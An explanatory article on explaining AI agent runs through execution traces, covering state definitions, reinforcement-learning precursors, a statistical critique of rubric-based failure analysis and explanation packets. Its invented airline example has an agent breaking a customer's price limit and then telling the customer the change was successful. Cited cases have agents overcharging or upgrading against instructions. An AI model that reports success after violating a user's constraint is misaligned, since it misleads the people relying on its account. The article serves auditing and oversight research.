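# Trajectory-Level Explanation of AI Agents

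## What does it mean to explain an agent's run?

Trajectory-level explanation is an approach within explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It applies to AI agents, which here means systems built on a large language model that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. Older XAI methods mostly explain one output of one model, such as the label a classifier gives to an email. Trajectory-level methods try to explain why an agent's whole attempt at a task, from the request to the final reply, turned out as it did.

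A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it inside a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a goal, standing instructions and a description of each available tool, such as a web search or an airline's booking system. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and the values to pass to it. The program executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop continues until the model writes a final reply or reaches its step limit. One such attempt at the goal is called a run, or trajectory. An action is whatever the agent does at a step, such as a tool call, a note to itself or a reply, and an observation is whatever comes back.

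The trace is the stored record of a run. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes traces as tool calls and their outputs, mixed with timestamps, call identifiers and other details that vary between agent frameworks. Some of the paper's traces, together with the instructions for the model that had to summarise them, came to more than 250,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so giving users the raw trace is not a practical way to explain a run.

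Interest in explaining whole runs grew as people began deploying agents with little human supervision. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a matter of responsibility, because an agent's risks depend on the course of its run, while most explainability research still concerns single outputs. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) starts from how people now build these systems, by combining a language model with search engines and code interpreters. An explanation of the model alone leaves out which tools the system used and how their results changed what it did next.

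### One prediction or many steps

The best-known older methods belong to feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. A doctor might learn from the simple model that sneezing and headache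 counted towards a patient's "flu" label and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Both methods presuppose a fixed mapping, y = f(x). An input x goes in, a prediction y comes out, and f stays put while someone varies x. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, set this against the run of an agent, which they write as a trajectory

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

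where s is the agent's state at a step, a the action it takes and o the observation it receives. Success and failure belong to the whole sequence. The dividing line is about what people judge, and has little to do with how the machine computes: a model with loops inside it still falls under y = f(x) as long as people judge it by a single prediction.

Some questions make sense only for the trajectory:

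- Why did the agent choose this tool?
- Why did it drop the plan it had been following?
- How did an error at one step spread to later ones?
- Why did it fail to recover after something went wrong?

Nobody needed a method for answering these questions about spam filters, because a spam filter has no plan to abandon and no later steps in which to recover from a mistake.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to the noon flight on Friday, provided the change costs less than $100 extra. The run goes like this:

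1. The agent looks up the booking. The record shows a fare of $220.
2. It searches for Friday flights. The results list a morning flight at $290 and a noon flight at $350.
3. It writes itself a note that the noon flight costs "$60 more".
4. It calls the tool that changes the booking to the noon flight.
5. It tells the customer that the change was successful.

The note at step 3 is wrong because $60 is the difference between the two Friday fares. The agent should have subtracted the $220 on the customer's own booking, which gives $130, well over the limit. It should then have left the booking unchanged and told the customer why.

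Suppose somebody applies LIME to the final reply, deleting bits of the text in the agent's context and checking whether the reply changes. The booking tool's confirmation would probably come out as the most important part, which would be correct but wouldn't help a customer who wants to know about the $130. Applied to the tool call at step 4, the same method would more likely point to the note, and applied to the note, it would point to the $290 and the $350. Chaining these three attributions by hand does lead back to the bad subtraction, but somebody has to know which steps to look at and in what order. Attribution scores also measure only what influenced an output, so the $220 fare would get a low score, even though the fault is that the agent should have used it and didn't.

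Chaduvula and colleagues give single-step attribution a supporting role, based on their experiments on airline and web tasks. They think it can still be informative if it comes with the other actions the agent could have taken, the state that shaped the choice, and a way to combine the local explanations into an account of the run, which is the hardest of the three to provide.

One can question the whole contrast, because a run is also a mapping from a request to an outcome and could be called f. But most of the input does not exist at the start. The agent has the fares only because it searched for them. If the $290 were deleted from the search result, the agent might search again, and every later step would then differ from the recorded one. Even with no deletion, a language model that samples its words may act differently on a second run. Each step's share of the credit is still well defined.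 *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) computes these shares with the same Shapley values that underlie SHAP, but only by running the agent again many times. The mathematics of attribution therefore applies to agents better than the contrast suggests, though the unit that receives the credit changes, and so does the experiment needed to assign it.

The flight example also shows why it is useful to distinguish the run from its trace. If the logging software had dropped the note at step 3, the remaining record would show a customer's limit, some fares and a booking change that breaks the limit. That record would fit equally well with the agent ignoring the limit or checking it with the wrong number. These errors need different repairs, and only the missing note favours one explanation over the other. Chaduvula and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their method, which relies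 on complete traces and may not get them.

People also want different things from an explanation of the same run. The customer wants to know why the change cost more than the agreed limit. A developer wants to know which step to fix, and an auditor may only care whether anything in the process checked the limit. According to Vineis and colleagues, most existing work on traces is for developers looking for bugs, whereas their own is for end users. They also do not try to judge whether the agent's final answer was right. It is reasonable to separate explanation from that judgment, since a run that ended well can need explaining too. For example, an agent may reach the right booking through two mistakes that cancel out.

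### What "state" refers to

The word "state", the s in the trajectory, means quite different things in different papers, and the choice of meaning determines what anyone can check.

Chaduvula and colleagues treat the agent's internal state as distinct from what the agent does and what it receives. Logs don't show this state directly. In their experiments, a language model judged whether each run broke rules of conduct, one of which required the agent to keep a coherent internal state. The judge saw only reconstructed traces, so its verdicts about state were inferences from the agent's conduct. In the flight example, the internal state would include whatever went on inside the model as it produced "$60 more", but an observer sees only the note. Seeing more would require methods that examine the model's own computations, which the paper deliberately leaves aside.

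Shah defines the state more concretely, as the exact context the agent decides from: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. All of this is text, so a developer can store it, restore it and rerun the agent from that point. For an ordinary language-model agent, it is also nearly everything that matters, because the model carries nothing else over from one call to the next. Just before step 3, the context holds the customer's limit and all three fares. It contains no errors, and on another attempt from the same state the agent might have written "$130 more". Just after step 3, the context includes the false note, and every later decision starts from it. This definition lets an observer see when the error entered the context, but not why the model subtracted the wrong number.

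In the work of Vineis and colleagues, the state is a ledger that their software builds from the trace after the run. It splits the customer's goal into separate requirements and records, for each one, whether the agent's next action treats it as settled and whether the trace holds evidence for it. For the flight, one requirement would be "extra cost below $100". The agent treats that requirement as settled when it changes the booking, but the fares returned by the tools do not support this. The ledger shows a gap between what the agent acted on and what it had grounds for, which neither the hidden internals nor the raw context displays. However, the ledger did not exist during the run. The explainer constructs it afterward, and a mistake in constructing it would look just like a mistake by the agent.

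*ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing diagnoses of failed runs, uses "state" in a further sense, to mean the state of the environment, regardless of the agent's point of view. In the flight example, this is the airline's database. The software restores an earlier state by re-executing the recorded actions from the beginning, and it checks that every observation is identical to the original, byte for byte. The airline's database changes only at step 4, so someone who looks only at this kind of state can see exactly what the damage was but can't learn anything about the subtraction.

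The definition of state matters when someone reports that an agent "lost track of the state". In the flight example, the agent had the right fare in its context from step 1 to the end, so it lost nothing in Shah's sense. We don't know whether it lost the fare internally. For experiments on language-model agents, the context definition seems the most useful, because the context is the only agent-side version of state that a researcher can record in full and then alter. But this definition doesn't cover what many people have in mind when they ask why an agent did something.

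### What a trajectory can explain, and what can explain it

The term "trajectory" is similarly ambiguous. Depending on the paper, it can mean what needs explaining or what provides the explanation.

Often the aim is to explain the whole run. An explanation of how the customer ended up with a ticket that cost $130 more has to cover the lookup, the search, the bad note, the booking change, and the lack of any further check on the note after step 3. Vineis and colleagues work at this level, as do Chaduvula and colleagues. An explanation of a whole run can go wrong by leaving out a step that mattered, even if each sentence in it is accurate.

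Other work explains a single action by looking at earlier parts of the same run. For the tool call at step 4, the candidates are the customer's request, the booking record, the search results and the note. The natural test is to change one of them and let the agent carry on. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this with an agent's written reasoning. It replaces one reasoning step with a thought that contradicts the original, runs the agent again from there, and compares the new final answer with the old one. In the flight example, that would mean changing "$60 more" in the note to "$130 more". If the agent then leaves the booking alone, the note affected its decision. If it changes the booking anyway, the decision didn't depend on the note, and an explanation that blames the subtraction is wrong even if it sounds plausible.

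The third use concerns runs from the agent's training. Perhaps the agent tends to compare whichever two prices are next to each other, for Friday flights and for everything else. Studying this one run won't show where that habit came from. An explanation would have to draw on the examples the model learned from, and it would explain the model's policy, which is the general rule that maps situations to actions.

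Papers of all these kinds describe attributing behaviour to trajectories or parts of them, which makes them easy to confuse, but their experiments are very different. Researchers can test whether an earlier step mattered by running the agent again with that step changed, whereas testing whether a run used in training mattered requires training the agent again without it.

### Precursors in reinforcement learning

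The idea of explaining agents through sequences came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and reward. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, observed that existing methods explained single decisions but gave people no overall picture of how an agent behaves. Their algorithm runs a trained agent in simulation and picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each state as I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) over the available actions, where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. A large gap means that, by the agent's estimate, a wrong move would greatly reduce future reward. The algorithm then cuts a short clip around each of the top-scoring moments. In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose which of two should play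 on their behalf. Their odds of picking the better player were about 12 times as high with these summaries as with clips from the start of play, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A second experiment, with 48 people, found that avoiding near-duplicate clips helped further when the two agents were close in skill. In both experiments, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the scoring relies on the agent's own estimates, so summaries of a badly trained agent may miss the moments a person would most want to see. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rightly classifies the method under policy summaries, since the clips show samples of what a policy does but don't explain why any one run went as it did.

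*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces an agent's decisions to its training data. The agents in the study learned from a fixed store of recorded runs: 60 in a small grid world, 717 in the video game Seaquest and 1,000 in a simulated running task called HalfCheetah. The method groups similar recordings and trains a new agent for each group, on all the data except that group. To explain a decision, it finds the new agents whose choice in the same situation differs most from the original agent's. Among the groups left out for those agents, it attributes the decision to the one whose removal changed the data least. In the grid world, it traced the decision to move right from one cell partly to recordings of distant parts of the grid, a link that inspecting the cell's features would not reveal. The evidence that such attributions are correct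 is more limited. Ten people who knew the grid world picked the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the other 30% to people failing to identify the real influences, but this assumes that the method had found them. They also report that the original agent matches or beats the retrained ones on estimated reward, as it should if each group holds something useful, yet in their Seaquest results two of the eight retrained agents score higher (87.3 and 89.2 against 86.0). When Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, they found partial support for three of its main claims and none for the claim from the human study. *TREX* (2026), which presents a method for agents that must balance several objectives, treats both papers as forerunners. Neither technique is easy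 to apply to agents built on language models. These agents do not normally come with a table of expected rewards for each action, and retraining them eight or ten times for one explanation would cost far too much.

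## Can feature attribution explain why a run failed?

Feature attribution is much easier to apply to a language-model agent than these reinforcement-learning methods, because it needs no table of expected rewards and no retraining. But Chaduvula and colleagues argue that it can't explain why a whole run failed. Their argument is good, but their three experiments support it much less than the paper's abstract suggests, mainly because none of them applies attribution to what an agent read.

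### A fixed input and one output

SHAP and LIME need a fixed input and an output that the model itself computes, and a failed run has neither. The input isn't fixed because the agent's actions produce most of it.

A less obvious difficulty is that SHAP explains a model's output, and a run's failure may not be one. *τ-bench* (also written TAU-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, grades a run by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The language model never outputs "failed", so there is no score for SHAP to divide among the words. SHAP can still explain the model's probability of making a certain tool call, but whether that call was a mistake depends on the customer's request and the contents of the database.

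Even for a single step, the question changes to why the agent took this action now instead of another available one, according to Chaduvula and colleagues. In the flight example from earlier, the agent at step 4 could have changed the booking, asked the customer to confirm, or replied that the noon flight was over the limit. The customer's interest in the noon flight makes all three more likely. An attribution method would probably score the request highly as a cause of the booking call, but that wouldn't explain why the agent booked instead of refusing. The note does explain it, because "$60 more" favours booking, whereas "$130 more" would have favoured refusing.

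A feature attribution method could explain the difference between the scores of two actions instead of the probability of one. But someone has to choose the second action, and an agent that can write any text has no complete list of alternatives. A classifier with only two labels avoids this problem because "why this label?" is the same question as "why this label and not the other?"

Other kinds of explanation need similar changes when applied to agents. A counterfactual explanation of a classifier looks for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. For an agent, the counterfactuals would have to include other plans and tool calls, and what would have followed from them. Concept-based methods test whether a model represents an idea people use, and for agents those ideas would have to include goals, constraints and the intended use of a tool.

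A researcher could pool many runs and plot how the success rate varies with some feature of them. This might reveal what tends to go along with failure, but as Chaduvula and colleagues point out, it doesn't show where or how a particular run went wrong.

I wouldn't say any of this rules attribution out. How much attribution loses in practice is an empirical question.

### Stable rankings for job advertisements

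The first experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues used text classifiers rather than agents. They trained two models to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores for words and word pairs. A term scores higher the more often it occurs in the advertisement and the rarer it is elsewhere. The other was a text CNN, a small neural network that looks for patterns in short stretches of words. The researchers used the Spearman correlation between feature rankings across altered inputs or repeated runs to measure how stable the attributions were. A value of 1 means the order never changed, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

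The logistic regression scored 0.86 and the CNN 0.61. The effects of individual words made sense. "Software" pushed predictions towards IT, "accounting" pushed them away, and "development", which can refer to many kinds of work, made almost no difference.

The abstract reports only the 0.86, as evidence that attribution works in the setting it was designed for. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, since a method that always returned the same ranking would score a perfect 1 whatever the model was doing. Logistic regression is also among the easiest models to explain, because its prediction is already a sum of contributions from the words. The CNN is more like a language model, and its rankings were considerably less stable. If this experiment has any bearing on agents, it suggests that attribution may become unstable once the model is a neural network, even when there is only one prediction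 to explain.

The next experiment, on agents, has no figure comparable to the 0.86, because the judge read each trace only once. A second reading would have shown how often it reached the same verdict.

### Six rules and a judge

Chaduvula and colleagues used runs from two benchmarks in the second experiment. In the 50 airline tasks of TAU-bench, an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini looked up, changed and cancelled bookings. In 33 tasks from AssistantBench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 used a web browser to find information. The traces came from software that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). It runs agents on many benchmarks and logs every call to the model.

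The team labelled the traces with Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce for searching and summarising agent transcripts. A user starts with a loose description of some behaviour, and Docent helps turn it into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether the behaviour occurred. A talk about the tool, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that this step is necessary because even people find it hard to agree on what counts as a behaviour such as sycophancy. A language model, in this case GPT-5, then applies the rubric to the transcripts one at a time.

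For each of the six rubrics, a flag means the judge rated the run as breaking that rule. The table gives the results for the airline tasks. The counts are reconstructed from the percentages Chaduvula and colleagues published, and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

| Rubric | What the agent should do | Flagged failures (of 19) | Flagged successes (of 31) | Prevalence ratio | Relative success rate |
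|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Act in line with the goal and the task's requirements | 12 | 13 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
| Plan adherence | Keep to a coherent plan over several steps | 4 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Tool correctness | Call tools with valid parameters | 6 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| Tool-choice accuracy | Pick the best tool for each part of the task | 5 | 9 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| State tracking consistency | Keep a coherent internal state across steps | 10 | 6 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
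| Error awareness and recovery | Notice failures and recover from them | 13 | 21 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The last two columns use measures that Kapoor and colleagues had applied to their own runs. Write f = 1 if the judge flagged a run and y = 1 if the run succeeded. Then

prevalence ratio = P(f = 1 | y = 0) / P(f = 1 | y = 1)

relative success rate = P(y = 1 | f = 1) / P(y = 1 | f = 0)

The prevalence ratio compares how common a flag is among failures and among successes. The relative success rate compares how often runs succeed with the flag and without it.

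The paper's headline figures come from state tracking. The judge flagged 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, which gives the "2.7 times". Flagged runs succeeded 37.5% of the time and unflagged runs 73.5% of the time. The flagged rate is 36 percentage points lower, or 49% lower in relative terms, which is the "49%" in the abstract. All three figures express the same finding because they come from the same four counts (10, 9, 6 and 25 runs).

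The airline percentages can't show whether the agents failed gradually or all at once, because each flag is a single yes or no for the whole run and doesn't record when something went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues read the results as slow failure, in which the early steps look reasonable but small inconsistencies build up until the agent makes a tool call it can't undo. This may well happen, and the flight example is a short version of it.

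Tool correctness showed the opposite pattern, with more flags among successful runs than failed ones. The suggested explanation is that these errors were minor and the agent recovered from them, perhaps while attempting something more complicated. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a set of scientific programming tasks, where the judge found a tool error in 98% of failed runs and in every successful one, so an accurate flag can be unrelated to the outcome.

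### Recounting the runs

The results table of Chaduvula and colleagues lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but the rubric percentages fit only 31 successes and 19 failures. For example, 52.6% is 10 out of 19, while the closest possible percentage with 22 failures is 54.5%. *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard kept by Kapoor's group, lists an o4-mini agent with the same accuracy (56%) and cost ($11.36) as the paper reports, so 28 successes is probably the right total. The rubric analysis therefore seems to have used different outcomes for at least three runs.

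Mislabeling the outcomes of just three of the 50 runs can change the prevalence ratio a lot. Suppose the flags were right but three runs counted as successes had really failed. The ratio would drop from 2.7 to 2.1 if the judge had flagged none of the three for state tracking, and rise to 5.5 if it had flagged all three.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, estimates how often a gap this large would appear by chance. Using the 19 and 31 as given, the p-value for state tracking is about 0.027. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if the researchers had singled out state tracking in advance. With six rubrics, though, at least one is more likely to pass by chance, so a common correction divides the threshold by six, to 0.0083. State tracking doesn't pass the corrected threshold, and neither does intent alignment, the next strongest, with a p-value of about 0.24. The p-value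 for state tracking rises to about 0.13 in the less favourable of the two scenarios for the three runs and falls to about 0.0005 in the more favourable one.

The approximate 95% confidence intervals are also wide, running from 1.2 to 6.3 for the prevalence ratio and from 0.26 to 0.99 for the relative success rate. I would read "49% lower" as "probably lower, by an unknown amount". Most people would expect losing track to be linked to failing, so I don't doubt that the link exists. But 50 runs of one agent aren't enough to measure its size or to establish that state tracking matters more than the other five rules.

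AssistantBench is a much worse case, because only two of its 33 runs counted as successes. (The reported accuracy is 17.39%, higher than 2 in 33, presumably because the benchmark gives partial credit.) The judge flagged tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, so the prevalence ratio is infinite. Chaduvula and colleagues call violations of tool choice and plan adherence "hard blockers". But if the 15 tool-choice flags had been assigned to the 33 runs at random, they would have missed both successes 29% of the time. The judge flagged only one run for plan adherence, and it failed, as did 30 of the other 32.

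An infinite ratio means little when only two runs succeeded. The judge flagged both for violating intent alignment, so no unflagged run succeeded. Reading this ratio in the same way would imply that an agent must ignore the user's intent to succeed.

### How good are the labels?

All of this assumes that the flags are correct. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's labels with human ones, although Docent lets users upload human labels for that purpose. They acknowledge that using a language model as the judge introduces subjectivity, even with fixed prompts.

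Kapoor and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They also used Docent with GPT-5, on different rubrics, and checked samples of the flagged runs by hand. People agreed with 94% of 36 flags for instruction following on the airline tasks, 87% of 49 on AssistantBench, and all 31 on a third benchmark. This is encouraging, but nobody checked the unflagged runs, so any violations the judge missed remain unknown. The rubrics were also more concrete. On the airline tasks, the judge used the instruction-following rubric to check whether the final tool call used the right tool with a wrong argument, which a reader can verify in the transcript.

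"Keeps a coherent internal state" is harder to check, because the judge could only infer that state from the agent's behavior. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* advises asking questions whose answers are evident from the transcripts, since language models are otherwise more likely to make things up.

Language-model judges seem to be worse at explaining errors than at locating them. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked professional annotators to review errors that judges had flagged in customer-service and coding runs. The annotators could mark a flag as correct, as correctly located but poorly reasoned, or as one the judge should not have raised. For the best judge, they agreed with the location of about 88% of flags and the reasoning of about 65%. In roughly a quarter of its flags, then, the judge located a real error but explained it badly. The 65% figure is more relevant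 here because an explanation has to give the right reason for a failure. The judges were open-weight models, so these rates may not hold for GPT-5.

The judges in that study saw only the steps up to the one they were judging, whereas GPT-5 read the whole trace, including the ending. If a conversation ends with an angry customer and a wrong booking, a judge that has seen the ending may find earlier inconsistencies that it would have overlooked in a run that ended well. Random labelling errors tend to hide a real link between flags and failure, but errors of this kind could create a false one.

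The success labels are also flawed. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, another page from Kapoor's group, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their specification or grading. The faults listed in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which describes the remaining 26 tasks, include answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answers that contradict the airline's policy, and requests that are impossible because the dates have passed. An agent that followed the policy perfectly could fail some of these tasks. Conversely, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks, because leaving the database unchanged is the correct result when, for example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The rubric analysis may therefore count some good runs as failures because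 the answer key is wrong, and some runs as successes because a confused agent never changed the database.

### SHAP applied to the flags

Only the third experiment combines attribution with agents. Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into a list of six yes-or-no values, one for each rubric. They trained a logistic regression to predict success or failure from these values and used SHAP to explain the model. The average absolute SHAP values were 0.473 for intent alignment, 0.422 for state tracking, 0.415 for tool correctness, and between 0.09 and 0.13 for the other three rubrics.

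The ranking looks sensible, but it needs careful reading. In a linear model, with the features treated as independent, the SHAP value of feature j in one run is

βj × (xj − average of xj)

where βj is the feature's weight and xj is 1 or 0. For a flag that occurs in a share p of the runs, the average absolute value works out as |βj| × 2p(1 − p). This expression is largest when half the runs have the flag, and the judge did flag half of them for intent alignment (25 of 50). It flagged only 16 for state tracking. Dividing out this factor, and assuming that the SHAP values cover all 50 runs, gives weights of about 0.95 for intent alignment and 0.97 for state tracking. Intent alignment therefore seems to come first because the judge flagged it more often, and not because a violation counted for more in the prediction.

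Absolute values also hide whether a feature is associated with success or failure. Tool correctness ranks third, almost level with state tracking, yet runs with that flag succeeded more often than runs without it. A developer who read the ranking as a list of causes of failure would try to fix something associated with success.

On their project page, Chaduvula and colleagues call the logistic regression a surrogate outcome predictor. They say in the paper that its SHAP attributions show what drives the surrogate's predictions, not what caused a particular run to fail. They conclude that attribution is useful for summaries over many runs but can't provide a diagnosis grounded in the trace.

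That conclusion is true of this experiment, but largely because of how the researchers set it up. Their comparison table marks SHAP and LIME as lacking awareness of time, tools and state, and the judge as having all three. But the judge had read the full trace, while SHAP had only six yes-or-no values, from which the researchers had already removed the time, tools and state. Those values allow only 64 combinations, and any two runs with the same combination must receive the same SHAP explanation, whatever else happened in them. SHAP also could not have revealed which rule a run had broken, because its inputs already contained that information.

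A fairer test would give both methods the same material. Researchers could plant a known mistake, such as a false price in a note, in each of a few hundred runs. They could then apply attribution to the agent's own context at each step, ask a judge to read the same traces, and count how often each method identified the planted mistake. Attribution might do badly, for the reasons in the original argument, or it might do quite well at tracing a bad tool call back to a bad note. Chaduvula and colleagues did not run attribution on the agent's context, so their results don't show which would happen.

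### Diagnosing one run

The abstract's claim that state-tracking inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%" is causal, and none of these experiments can establish causation. Hard tasks could cause both the inconsistency and the failure, in which case preventing the inconsistency might change little. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions. They add that rubrics are coarse and can hide the details of a decision, that Docent offers little support for testing causes by intervention, and that the findings may not extend to robots, teams of agents or agents with long-term memory. Kapoor and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own flags. They explain that testing whether correcting an error would have made a run succeed requires restoring the agent and its environment at that point, correcting the error and letting the run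 continue.

I think a more modest claim is correct. Diagnosing one run can explain why that run failed, which an average over many runs can't. In one airline run that Kapoor and colleagues found using Docent, the customer had a budget of $1,000 and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. In another, a customer asked to keep the return flights in economy and the agent moved every flight to business class. A benchmark would give both runs a zero. Reading the traces would help the customers understand their bills, but a statistic about state tracking wouldn't.

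Reading them can also show that the results themselves are worthless. The same search revealed that the examples given to one airline agent included tasks from the test itself, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after spending about $1,000 on the evaluation. (The agent that Chaduvula and colleagues studied was a different one.)

The six flags alone don't provide this kind of diagnosis, because they identify which rule the agent broke but not where. In the flight example, a state-tracking flag would be consistent with the bad subtraction at step 3, but also with the agent forgetting which passenger it was talking to. To be useful to the customer or the developer, the flag has to come with the step, the fares available to the agent and the number it wrote down. Chaduvula and colleagues propose to supply these in a bundle they call the Minimal Explanation Packet.

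## What ties an explanation to the run it describes?

The Minimal Explanation Packet has three parts: the explanation artifact, which a person reads; the evidence and execution context, which are the records behind it; and the verification signals, which are checks that help a reader judge whether to trust it. A customer told that the agent miscalculated a fare difference has to take this on trust unless the packet includes the fares and the agent's note, which let them do the subtraction themselves.

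Chaduvula and colleagues designed the packet for both single predictions and agents. For their job-advertisement classifier, the artifact is a set of SHAP or LIME scores. The context is the advertisement's text, the predicted label and the model's confidence. The check is how stable the word ranking is. For an airline agent, the artifact is a trace that links the agent's reasoning to its tool calls. The context includes the customer's request, the observation at each step, the tools' inputs and outputs, any retrieved documents, and changes to the agent's plan or memory. The checks are rubric flags and replays, in which someone runs the agent again from a recorded point.

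In the agent's packet, the artifact and the context overlap so much that the trace could serve as its own explanation. Raw traces can be far too long to read, so the artifact needs to be a short account that cites the supporting step for each claim. Chaduvula and colleagues also accept a summary of tool calls as an artifact, which is closer to such an account than a raw trace is.

They judge explanations of both kinds by four criteria:

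| Criterion | What it concerns | For a single prediction | For an agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much behaviour the explanation covers | One output | Actions, tools and state changes across the run |
| Grounding | Its link to observable evidence | Input features, coefficients, saliency maps | Tool arguments, retrieved evidence, feedback, logs |
| Reliability | Evidence that it reflects what the system did | Stability when the input changes slightly | Replays, and rubric statistics for failed and successful runs |
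| Auditability | Support for debugging and oversight | Inspecting features afterward | Replaying steps, locating failures, checking tool calls |

### A signed record for auditors

Raza and colleagues, whose team shares four members with Chaduvula's, use the same name for a rather different packet. Their system produces a standard record whenever it reaches a decision. The record contains a summary of the plan with the alternatives the agent rejected, identifiers for its sources, and every tool input, output and error. It also lists any safety rules the run triggered, measured differences in treatment between groups, and an estimate of energy use. Timestamps, digital signatures and hashes are included too. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file almost certainly changes the code, so an auditor can detect later tampering.

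Before releasing a decision, the software also checks that this packet has a valid signature, that the hashes match the recorded run, that the agent's plan and actions agree closely enough, and that differences between groups are small enough. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and rolls the decision back.

The flight change would probably pass because the log is intact, the agent did what it planned, and the case involves no comparison between groups. Even a failed check would come too late if the gate ran after step 4 and the airline didn't allow the change to be reversed.

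Raza and colleagues also give a formula for faithfulness, for an agent that answers research questions with citations:

Af = |Dcite ∩ Dret| / max{1, |Dcite|}

Here Dcite is the set of sources the answer cites and Dret is the set the agent retrieved. Suppose the airline's agent had told the customer that the noon flight cost $60 more, citing the booking record and the search results. It retrieved both, so the score would be a perfect 1 even if that price were wrong. The formula detects invented sources but not false claims about real ones. This is a much weaker test than the survey's own definition of faithfulness, under which an explanation should reflect the system's actual computation and decision path.

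The survey is also inconsistent about what belongs in the packet. It lists seven kinds of information that developers should make visible, including the agent's beliefs and memory, but its formal definition of the packet omits those two. The sample packet has no field for memory either, although a separate list of requirements includes memory access patterns and state snapshots. The false note in the flight example is neither a tool input nor a tool output, so a developer who copied the sample could easily leave out the most important line of the run. Raza and colleagues leave testing the packet on a working system to future work.

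### A packet for the flight change

Here is a complete packet for the flight example, in the three-part form. The replay counts and flags are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation artifact | The change cost $130 more than the original ticket, over the $100 limit (request, steps 1 and 2). The agent noted the difference as $60 (step 3) and then changed the booking (step 4). It had probably compared the two Friday fares instead of using the $220 on the booking (inferred from steps 1 to 3). |
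| Evidence | Request: move to the noon flight on Friday if the change costs less than $100 extra. Step 1: booking record, $220. Step 2: search results, $290 for the morning flight and $350 for the noon flight. Step 3: note, "$60 more". Step 4: booking call and confirmation, $350. Step 5: reply to the customer. |
| Execution context | The full text the model read before each step, the tool definitions, the model version, the sampling settings and the timestamps. |
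| Verification signals | Replay: in 10 new attempts from just before step 3, the agent wrote "$60 more" 7 times. Invariant: stated extra cost $60, recalculated extra cost $130, check failed. Rubric flags: violations of intent alignment and state tracking, none of tool correctness. |

The artifact includes the word "probably" because the log contains the number 60 but not the subtraction that produced it. Of the three recorded fares, only the two Friday fares differ by $60, so the inference is strong. Readers should still be able to tell which claims come from the log and which come from the explanation's writer.

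### What each check would catch

Replay consistency means the agent does the same thing when it is rerun under the same conditions, with the same random seed and tool results. It is mostly a check on the record. If the original run produced "$60 more" and the replay produces "$130 more", the log may lack something that influenced the run, the model may have changed, or the seed may not fully control the model's output. Replay consistency wouldn't catch the bad subtraction, because an exact replay would repeat it.

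If the agent writes a wrong note in seven of ten replays with different random seeds, that suggests it tends to make this error, while one in ten would suggest bad luck. Neither result would support an explanation that the agent always compares whichever prices are next to each other.

An invariant is a relation that should hold throughout the run. For the flight, it is

stated extra cost = new fare − old fare

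The agent stated an extra cost of $60, but the fares differ by $350 − $220 = $130, so the check fails at step 3 and could block the booking. No other check in the packet is as precise. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and the software has to recognise "$60 more" as a claim about these two fares. The agent's claim would have passed a simpler rule that the stated extra cost must be below $100.

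A language-model judge can apply a rubric without a rule about fares. It could flag the run for violating the customer's intent because the change broke the limit. It would have no reason to flag tool correctness, since the booking call had valid parameters. If the judge accepted "$60 more" without redoing the subtraction, it might flag nothing.

### Do these checks test the explanation?

Another packet for the same run could contain the false explanation that the airline raised the noon fare between the search and the booking. The rubric flags, replay counts and failed invariant would be the same as before. None of these signals depends on the content of the explanation, so they can't help a reader decide which packet to believe.

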